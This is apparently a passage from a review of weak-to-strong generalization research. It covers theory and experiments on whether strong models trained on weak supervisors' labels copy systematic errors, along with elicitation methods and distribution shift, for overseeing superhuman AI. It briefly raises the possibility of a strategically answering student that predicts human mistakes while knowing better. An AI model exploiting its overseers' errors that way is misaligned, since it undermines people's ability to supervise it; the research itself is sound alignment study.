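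Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about plain finetuning. They treat a strong model as a mixture of ways of answering, such as different personas, and assume that the supervisor uses the desired one but less competently. In one of their examples, a small model told to talk like a pirate does so, but wrongly says that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The aim is for the strong model to learn the voice without the mistakes.

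In their mathematical version, finetuning pulls the student towards the weak labels, while a second force of strength η holds it near its original behaviour. If the supervisor is biased, meaning that it errs in a consistent direction, the student's expected error is at least

[1/(1+η)]² × (supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1+η)]² × (original model's squared bias)

plus a further term that is never negative. With η at 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With a very large η, it barely changes and never learns the voice. If both squared biases are 4 and η is 1, the expression comes to 2. No value of η makes it zero.

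That 2 is still lower than the supervisor's 4. Under this result, a student can beat its supervisor and have a positive PGR, but it cannot reach the target by plain finetuning alone. If the supervisor's errors are random noise instead, they average out with η at 0, although the student needs more labels than it would with correct labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, a 2026 analysis of linear regression, similarly finds that a student can filter out its supervisor's random errors, but that what the supervisor is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do.

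The pessimistic result is compatible with the misfit theorem. Somerstep and colleagues let the student learn any linear rule, including the supervisor's wrong one. With enough labels and no constraints, the student reproduces that rule, so misfit is zero. The student in the coin example, by contrast, had prior knowledge that ruled out most wrong answers. It is still unclear which assumption better describes a real language model during finetuning.

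### Refining the labels

Somerstep and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by changing the labels before any training. They put some of the supervisor's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, then have the strong model answer the remaining training questions. It can infer from the examples that it should talk like a pirate, while using its own knowledge of films. Finetuning then uses these answers in place of the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the error from inferring the wrong persona shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly for a worse supervisor.

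The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and another model scored the answers for content and style from 1 to 10. After plain finetuning, the finetuned models had the right style but scored well below the original models on content. Training on refined labels mostly avoided this loss. In mathematics, plain finetuning often made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse, while refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either method.

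They also compared refinement with a stand-in for the confidence loss. With one supervisor, refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the stand-in scored 7.9 and 2.4. But they couldn't change how OpenAI's models were trained, so for the stand-in they gave the student two answers to each question, one from each model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the confidence loss itself.

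This remedy for imitation saliency works only if the strong model already gives good answers when prompted. Burns and colleagues conjectured that pretraining leakage, the other main disanalogy on their list, helps prompting more than finetuning, so leakage could be a particular problem for this method.

Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the strong model as it was before weak supervision. PGR doesn't include this comparison, so a student could recover half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling and still be worse than the original strong model.

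### Learning from almost random labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives a much more hopeful result. Its supervisor is barely better than a coin toss, and the student can represent everything the supervisor learned, yet under some conditions the student becomes almost perfectly accurate.

Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases well. In this analysis, the supervisor has learned from too few correct examples, so its rule contains only a faint trace of the right pattern among much irrelevant detail. The right pattern is more prominent in the student's pretrained features than in the supervisor's, and the irrelevant detail is spread thinly over a huge number of other features. As the student trains on more of the supervisor's labels, the right pattern's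 influence on its predictions can grow faster than that of the irrelevant detail.

The student's accuracy depends on the ratio of useful signal to noise in what it has learned:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(signal/noise)

Equal amounts of signal and noise give 75% accuracy. Ten times as much signal as noise gives about 97%, and a tenth as much gives about 53%, which is close to guessing. The student succeeds only if the number of weak labels passes a threshold that depends on how prominent the right pattern is in each model's features.

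The condition on the supervisor's errors is that they must be inconspicuous to the student. Wu and Sahai expect that if the supervisor's mistaken pattern were moderately prominent in the student's features, the student would eventually copy it, given enough weak labels. They haven't proved this, but it is close to the worry Burns and colleagues had about future models. It is also more precise than the entry, because the student's ability to represent human errors would cause the problem only if those errors were prominent in its features.

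### A change in the mix of data

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) identify a condition concerning the data on which each model trains. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually goes with the right answer without determining it. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model may partly learn to recognize the background. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures form a minority group on which that shortcut fails.

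Liu and colleagues compare the minority group's share of the data used to train the supervisor with its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor given enough of these labels, but if they differ, it can do worse than the supervisor however many labels it gets.

The formulas make it possible to work out a case. Suppose the minority made up 40% of the supervisor's training data, and the final test is balanced. Suppose also that the two models encode backgrounds in unrelated ways, that the groups are five standard deviations apart in the supervisor's features, and that weak labels are unlimited. In the simplest version of the model, and leaving out a common factor:

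- The supervisor's error is 2 + 25 × (0.5 − 0.4)² = 2.25.
- If the minority is also 40% of the student's data, the student's error is 1.
- If it is only 10% of the student's data, the student's error is 1 + 25 × (0.1 − 0.4)² = 3.25.

Roughly, a supervisor judges less reliably when the mix of cases differs from the one it learned from, and the student learns the resulting errors.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in image classification, using four datasets and several pairs of pretrained models. Surprisingly, when the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, giving the student a balanced set made the gain smaller. Balanced data would normally help, but here it increased the mismatch.

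The paper also reports a partial remedy, retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident with a training objective that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. This doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority, which helps because supervisors may not know which shortcuts they are using.

### What the student must already know

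If weak labels only elicit knowledge that the student gained in pretraining, pretraining leakage raises the question of how much of that knowledge the student needs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a case in which pretraining roughly narrows down where the answer lies but doesn't supply it.

In this setup, each input is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and the reward for a task depends only on the point's position along one direction. Pretraining has narrowed the possible directions to a smaller subspace with *s* dimensions, and the student has to find the right direction from a weak model's ratings. The number of ratings it needs grows roughly as *s* to the power 1.5 and doesn't depend on *d*. If pretraining leaves a subspace with twice as many dimensions, the student needs about 2.8 times as many ratings.

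In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a relevant subspace of 128, the relevant parts of a weakly supervised student came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps. A student trained on correct labels had not finished learning after 20 million steps. But the weakly supervised student trained almost entirely on inputs from the relevant subspace, while the other trained on inputs from the whole space, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

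On this account, the student doesn't need to have seen the task performed. An ability learned through reinforcement learning could be easy to elicit if the model represents it compactly, and one that people often demonstrate in the training data could be hard to elicit if the model's knowledge of it is diffuse. The distinction Burns and colleagues drew between observed and latent abilities may therefore be a proxy for how the model organizes what it knows. Leakage would still make today's results too optimistic if web text gives models unusually compact knowledge of the tasks in the experiments, but the analysis doesn't show whether it does.

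In one of the earlier results, training the student on chatbot answers before giving it any ratings raised PGR. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this training focused the student on the relevant kind of input. If so, the improvement need not have come from leaked high-quality answers, although their analysis doesn't rule that out.

Their theorem is less encouraging about poor supervisors, because it requires the supervisor's error on the task to be small. It also doesn't guarantee that the student will be more accurate on that task than the supervisor. The student surpasses its supervisor by keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. The permitted error shrinks as the subspace grows, so the abilities that are hardest to locate need the most accurate supervision. This is a problem for supervising superhuman systems, because people would probably judge those abilities least accurately.

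### Conditions missing from the 2023 list

The 2023 paper's list of disanalogies doesn't include the mismatch that Liu and colleagues describe; the closest entry is about different types of errors. In the main experiments, supervisors labeled new examples of the same kinds of task they had trained on. People who supervise superhuman systems will have learned to judge mostly human work, but will have to judge work unlike any they have seen. This difference probably makes the experimental results too optimistic.

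The list also leaves out the number of weak labels and the length of training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student with exactly the same capacity as its supervisor can still do better, because a limited number of labels doesn't give it enough information to reproduce the supervisor exactly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that when data are abundant, a student can correct its supervisor's labels early in training and then get worse if training continues. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that under favourable conditions the student's error is proportional to the square of its supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. With other stopping times or more complicated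 tasks, the student's gain over its supervisor can be smaller or disappear.

Burns and colleagues knew that overtraining mattered, but they did not list the amount of data or training as a disanalogy. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point with correct answers gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with weak labels. They also limited their finding that larger students copy fewer errors to settings with relatively little finetuning data. The effect of adding labels depends on the kind of error, because more labels help a student average out random mistakes but also help it learn systematic ones. If developers train future models on far more human judgements than these experiments used, and human errors are mostly systematic, today's results are too optimistic.

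The theory also suggests that the experiments could be too pessimistic because the supervisor and student share training, another difference missing from the list. Liu and colleagues prove that the gain is larger when the two models represent the data differently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers the intuitive explanation that the two models can have complementary knowledge. This could be how a student that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a supervisor at 70%. People should differ from their students more than small models do. But a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may represent many questions much as people do, including the ones people get wrong, which would reduce this advantage.

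All of these results are conditional, and they come from models such as linear predictors and two-layer networks, which are far simpler than the systems they stand in for. None of the proofs covers a student that chooses its answers strategically. Still, the results give good reason to think that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, and that a student needs suitable features before weak labels can help it. No theorem can establish whether human misconceptions will be more prominent than the truth in a future model's features, because that depends on the model.

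## Experiments that change one listed difference at a time

Theory does not settle how real language models behave when their supervisors make systematic mistakes. One way to find out is to change one listed difference in the same testbed and see whether the result changes. Burns and colleagues did this for imitation saliency in the appendices of their paper, and other groups have since run experiments relevant to the rest of their list.

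### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. They can both be right on at most 70% of the questions, so they must both be wrong on at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, chess and preference prediction, agreement after plain finetuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

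Larger students copied the supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to learn whatever pattern the labels contain.

Taken alone, this trend looks like evidence against imitation saliency, because if it continued, superhuman models would copy their supervisors' errors even less. Burns and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the trend may exist only in the testbed, where students have had little practice at predicting their supervisors. The observation fits both readings because it doesn't isolate how easily a student can represent its supervisor's errors.

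Less copying doesn't guarantee a higher PGR either. In chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but had lower PGR. A chess position has many possible moves, so a student can avoid its supervisor's bad move and still not find the best one.

### Making errors easier to copy

To test the mechanism directly, Burns and colleagues needed a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce exactly. For each science question in SciQ, they extracted the features, a long list of numbers, that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the features. A supervisor could use only the first features in the list (the first 300, for example), while its student could use more. The student could match its supervisor perfectly by giving the extra features zero weight.

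Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled 13,000 more. Students trained on those labels were only slightly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy exactly, so that the errors followed no pattern. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

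The most revealing experiment combined the two kinds of error. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. The student had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones, as several of the theoretical results suggest it would.

A linear probe is much simpler than a finetuned language model, so it is helpful that a separate experiment varied the pattern of errors during finetuning. On each of three datasets, Burns and colleagues compared the weak model's own labels with five artificial sets that contained the same number of errors. They made these by starting from correct labels and flipping:

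- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the examples that the same strong model got right with the most confidence.

PGR varied greatly between these sets, although all were equally accurate. When trained on the weak model's own labels, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. It learned to reproduce errors much faster when they fell on the longest examples, presumably because length is an easy pattern to pick up. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

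PGR measured with one supervisor therefore poorly predicts PGR with another that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. This supports the entry about types of errors, although none of these labels came from people. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that generalize well, such as random noise, and that these are very unlike the human errors they ultimately care about.

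In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion of whether the proposed answer was correct, then asked the student for its own judgment. The student could match its training labels just by repeating the supervisor's opinion.

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Supervisor's opinion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
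| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Plain finetuning recovered almost nothing. More surprisingly, the confidence loss, which was meant to help students disagree with their supervisors, lost almost all of its advantage on average, though it still produced worthwhile gains on several of the nine tasks. The paper's most encouraging results relied on this method, so they seem no less vulnerable to imitation than the plain finetuning results.

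The test probably exaggerates the danger, though, because the student could read the supervisor's opinion on the test questions too. A future model working on a problem that nobody has judged would first have to predict what a person would say about it. That could be easy for a common misconception and very hard for a technical question where people's guesses vary.

### Whether future models will copy people this easily

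These experiments showed that a student gains little from training on its supervisor's labels if it can easily reproduce the supervisor's systematic errors. The imitation saliency entry also includes the claim that future models will find human errors this easy to reproduce. The experiments can't show how likely that is, because the researchers created the condition themselves. They therefore support the entry's mechanism, but the entry doesn't yet count as a hit.

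One can get some evidence about the missing half by measuring how similar errors are in models that nobody has altered for the purpose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* does this for pairs of language models. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so its measure corrects for chance. In its simplest form, which builds on earlier work on image classifiers, the chance that two unrelated models with accuracies *a* and *b* are both right or both wrong is

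expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

and their similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

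The researchers measured similarity before weak-to-strong training, then trained each student with the confidence loss. They used 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 paper. Students improved less on tasks where their errors were already more like their supervisors', with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this was because similarity is also correlated with the difference in accuracy between the two models. After the researchers controlled for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity therefore helps predict which students will benefit, but much less than the −0.85 correlation suggests. The researchers also say that this is only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the smaller gains would require making a model's errors less similar without making it less capable,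 and how to do that is an open problem.

The same experiments show that students learn things from weak labels that they did not already know. The weakly supervised students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. The paper attributes this to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some of these correct answers could come from ordinary variation between training runs, since any change from a wrong answer on a two-choice question gives the right one. But if the paper's explanation is correct, a student that combined both models' knowledge could exceed the strong ceiling.

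*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. Among models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, which is a bad sign for plans in which one advanced model supervises another. This result is consistent with the finding that larger students copy less, because those students were far more capable than their supervisors.

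The comparison didn't include people, so its implications for human supervisors are less clear. The paper mentions a 2021 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that image classifiers trained on more data tended to make more human-like mistakes. If language models are following the same trend, the condition behind imitation saliency is becoming more likely. But Burns and colleagues were worried that models could predict people's mistakes while knowing better, which is different from making the same mistakes.

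### Abilities that nobody demonstrated in pretraining

Pretraining leakage is harder to manipulate. Testing it directly would require training two large language models on nearly the same text, with demonstrations of some task removed for one of them, and this would be very expensive. Burns and colleagues instead used image models trained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. A DINO model may represent different photographs of dogs in similar ways, but its training data never labels them "dog".

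The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labeled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the researchers trained linear probes on the features of two DINO models to predict those labels. They tested the probes on another 10,000 pictures.

| DINO model used as student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
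| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

A student can therefore beat its supervisor at a task whose answers it never saw in pretraining, so leakage can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. But leakage might still have inflated the results on language tasks. The image experiment changed the data type, the models and the training method all at once, so there is little point in comparing its performance gap recovered (PGR) with the language figures.

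The categories were also easy for this purpose, because people can see what is in a photograph and a model that learns to describe pictures compactly is likely to represent the objects in them. Superhuman abilities may not be organized so conveniently. Burns and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and asked for more systematic work.

A later experiment is closer to the original worry because it uses a language model on a task that people do badly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which author was more likely to be male. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a model finetuned on correct labels and 79.7% for one trained without outside labels.

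The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has the model label the examples itself. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The labels should also obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the overall score, and sometimes keeps ones that don't, so that the search is less likely to get stuck. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, ICM scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for finetuning on correct labels. On recognizing common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%, respectively.

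The gender result is mild evidence against the idea that latent superhuman abilities will be hard to elicit. The model had an ability that people lack, and ICM elicited it without labels. But blog posts often reveal the writer's gender, so the pretraining text may have contained many examples that were effectively labelled. The posts used here come from a research dataset published in 2006, which could also have been in that text. Wen and colleagues could not check for this contamination because the training data for their Llama models is not public. They argue that it is unlikely to explain all their results, since ICM also worked on private data from a commercial model.

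Training without a supervisor removes the risk that the model will imitate one, but it makes pretraining even more important. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls such methods semi-supervised when the whole training process is considered, because the pretrained model supplies the information that labels would otherwise provide. If leakage makes today's abilities artificially easy to elicit, ICM should be at least as vulnerable as weak-to-strong training.

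Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and ICM's labels worked better. They put the labeled examples in a prompt, which leaves far fewer examples over which random errors can average out, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that random errors do the least harm. They suspect that ICM's labels also match the model's own understanding of the task more closely. A mistake that the model would have made anyway does little harm, whereas a randomly flipped label makes the task less clear.

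### People as weak supervisors

The most direct way to test the entry about types of errors is to use human supervisors, as Burns and colleagues proposed with their third-graders. Wen and colleagues did this on a very small scale in the blog experiment, where five annotators labeled 48 pairs of posts for use as examples in a prompt. Only 53.8% of the labels were correct, barely better than guessing, and the prompted model performed worse than it could with correct labels.

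One would expect this result from such poor labels, whoever wrote them. Testing whether human errors are especially harmful would require comparing the annotators' labels with equally inaccurate labels from a small model, as in the experiments on error patterns. It would also require more labels, since 48 are too few for even random errors to average out reliably.

Wen and colleagues also finetuned a model on ordinary crowdworkers' judgements of which chatbot answer was more helpful and harmless. It scored 65.5%, against 68.0% for ICM. The correct answers in this test were majority votes among four people, so the crowdworkers were weak supervisors only in that one person's opinion is less reliable than a group's. The result is only weak evidence about supervisors who lack the knowledge to judge an answer.

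### Patterns more prominent than the truth

ICM finds a concept that comes naturally to the model, which may not be the one the user had in mind. A test designed to show this weakness used pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases, in which the prompt stated the right concept but something else stood out more. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from correct labels on an easy task in the hope that this would carry over to a difficult one. In one experiment, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of them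 at random. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

The researchers suggest that the character's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient feature to the model. That is plausible, but they seem to have inferred each feature's salience largely from the damage it did. An independent measure of salience would strengthen the argument.

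They found a similar problem with political statements, each labeled for both truth and political leaning. When the prompt asked about truth, the answers from nearly every method matched the political leaning better than the truth label. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

These results are a different kind of evidence for the mechanism behind imitation saliency. A future model trained on human text should represent people's opinions well, and here someone's opinion led models away from correct answers even though no supervisor was training them to copy it. However, Canavan and colleagues tested only prompting and linear probes, not weak-to-strong training or any other finetuning, and they replaced ICM with a prompting method that needs less compute.

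Finetuning could behave differently because it changes what stands out to the model. In the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% across a group of language tasks. Finetuning the model on weak labels before training the same kind of probe raised the average to 78%. Training on these flawed labels made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even where the model's own answers were still wrong.

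### Unfamiliar data

The theoretical work suggested that problems can arise when a supervisor learns from one mix of cases and then labels another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of this, with AlexNet as the supervisor and the larger of the two DINO models as the student. AlexNet learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures, then labeled pictures with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. They compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

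They also used three datasets with naturally occurring shifts: images from wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different years.

| Accuracy | AlexNet | Student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
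| Satellite images, different years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

Plain finetuning had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 61% on ordinary ImageNet, but averaged only 1.8% across the three shifted datasets. With the confidence loss, the average on the shifted datasets was 2.8%. Burns and colleagues reported 41.5% for plain finetuning with the same pair of models, so other details of the setup also matter, but they can hardly explain a fall from 61% to 2%.

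The effect on text was milder. On product reviews, PGR fell from 31% for familiar reviewers to 11% for unfamiliar ones with Llama models, and from 53% to 30% with Qwen models. When supervisors trained to judge helpfulness judged harmlessness instead, PGR was about 22%, almost the same as the 23% for supervisors trained on harmlessness. The students had more training examples in the unfamiliar settings (three times as many for harmlessness), so these comparisons may understate the effect.

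The 2023 list did not predict the image results. Students failed to beat their supervisors in a setting that is closer to the target situation in one important respect. Counting the entry on types of errors as a prediction of this would let that entry cover almost any failure. This experiment also creates its difference deliberately, but there is much less doubt that people supervising superhuman systems will face unfamiliar work. It is much harder to say how large the shift will be, or whether it will harm human judgement as much as it harmed AlexNet's performance.

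As a partial remedy, Jeon and colleagues trained several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with the examples on which all the supervisors agreed. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct answers. With three supervisors, this method raised average PGR on the shifted image datasets to 16%, a large improvement but still far from what the student could do with correct labels.

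Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which the labels are correct but cover only easy examples. They used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how human players do on them. Models finetuned on easy puzzles improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before finetuning and sometimes slightly worse. So correct labels are not enough if the labeled examples are too different from the ones that matter.

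### Balanced data and answerable questions

The 2023 paper's list leaves out another convenient feature of its language experiments. Burns and colleagues adjusted their datasets so that the two possible answers were about equally common, and the confidence loss used this balance by treating half of the examples in each batch as positive. In an appendix, they mention that several versions of the confidence loss performed poorly on very unbalanced data. Many safety tasks are unbalanced because, for instance, malicious code is rare compared with harmless code.

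Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of the training data for their own methods and got mixed results. On mathematics problems, some probes trained only on incorrect solutions surprised the researchers by doing at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set. Probes trained only on correct solutions did worse. In another experiment, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Their score was how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. That method had learned from a separate, easy task and never used the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Imbalance is therefore a risk for some methods, but these results don't justify expecting it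 to make every method fail.

The remaining experiment is relevant to one item on Bowman and colleagues' list, that their questions were unambiguous. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident verdicts on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the opinions. Some methods distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones well, but every method without access to correct labels for the mixed data was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. This suggests that ambiguous questions will produce too much confidence as well as more mistakes. The mixture was rather artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and some methods simply learned to tell which dataset a statement came from. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people working with an assistant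 would notice that a question had no settled answer.

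## Transfer to other tasks, other models and production training

Failures outside the original testbed are more realistic than those in controlled experiments, but their causes are harder to identify. The first such failures appeared in the 2023 paper itself.

### Chess and reward modelling

The well-known figure of about half the gap comes from language tasks. Burns and colleagues also tried plain finetuning on reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. It usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was trained with nearly as much computing power as the student. Developers use reward models to align chatbots, so the method did worst on the task closest to its intended use.

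In the chess experiments, the student was given a position from a puzzle and had to write the best next move. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose, so extrapolating to superhuman students would lead to opposite conclusions for the two kinds of task.

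The remedies didn't transfer reliably either. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for a larger one still. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models substantially improved the chess results, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Reward models benefited more from extra training on the chatbot answers without their ratings. This raised PGR to about 30–40% when combined with stopping at the ideal moment, which nobody could identify without correct answers.

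Both main entries on the 2023 list could explain part of the contrast. Web text contains many questions like those in the language datasets but probably few comparisons of ChatGPT's answers, so leakage may have helped more with the language tasks. Imitation also contributed, because students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data. But stopping training at the best point added only about 5 percentage points in reward modelling, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained. Neither entry obviously predicts that PGR falls with student size in chess but rises with it on language tasks.

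Burns and colleagues already knew these results when they published their list, and nobody has established the cause of the contrast, so it would be unfair to count this as either a correct or an incorrect prediction.

### Other pairs of models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. On four of the 25 datasets, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

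EleutherAI reproduced the basic result with two models from different companies, which didn't share a pretraining dataset as the models in the 2023 experiments did. Weak-to-strong generalization evidently doesn't require the supervisor and student to come from the same family, though a person still differs from a Llama model much more than a Qwen model does.

EleutherAI had less success in improving on ordinary weak-to-strong training. The team had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, but performance didn't consistently improve. Removing the examples on which a simple probe disagreed most with the supervisor generally made results worse. The confidence loss beat the ordinary training objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.135).

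Jeon and colleagues also tried several other pairs of models as part of their work on unfamiliar data. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, they obtained these average PGRs:

| Student | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29.5% | 29.4% |

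In both families, the larger student recovered more of the gap, as on the 2023 language tasks. The confidence loss never helped. (It did help with all four pairs of image models that they tried, by up to 8 percentage points.)

EleutherAI pointed out that the confidence loss had also made little difference at such sizes in 2023. Neither replication included a student close to GPT-4's size, so neither tests the figure of nearly 80%.

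EleutherAI concluded that results vary too much across tasks and model sizes to assume that a superhuman student has generalized well. People would need to check the student's answers against ones more reliable than ordinary human judgement.

### Tasks closer to safety

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) called the 2023 tasks' reliance on binary classification an important disanalogy, a point the 2023 paper had only implied. They trained small models to recognize unsafe prompts, continue text without producing toxic language, and judge whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

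| | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing unsafe prompts (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 |
| Toxicity of the text produced (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

The safety figures give a PGR of 0.18. For toxicity, Ye and colleagues report 0.373, which seems to be a mistake. The student closed 0.037 of a 0.059 gap, so PGR by their formula is about 0.63, and 0.373 is the share of the gap left open. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's safety score slightly, to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisors improved more than the student did.

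Only the toxicity task tests the difference that Ye and colleagues named. The safety and legal tasks still have only two possible answers, though their subjects are closer to alignment. ChatGPT helped write the safe prompts in the safety data, while the unsafe ones came from published collections, so a model could do fairly well by learning to recognize the source. A positive toxicity result from GPT-1 and GPT-2 is slight evidence that weak-to-strong generalization can also occur with longer outputs. It has little bearing on work that people find hard to judge, because an automatic tool measured the toxicity.

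Members of the same group later studied tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a strong model on a weak model's action sequences, including failed attempts. They organized the attempts into trees that show where successful and failed ones diverge, and reported substantial improvements in reasoning and decision-making. This method requires a way to tell which attempts failed, and people supervising a superhuman system might not have one.

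### Many abilities at once

Burns and colleagues trained a separate student for each task, but a commercial model needs many abilities. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained each student on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking. Their models had 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each model except the largest supervised the next larger one.

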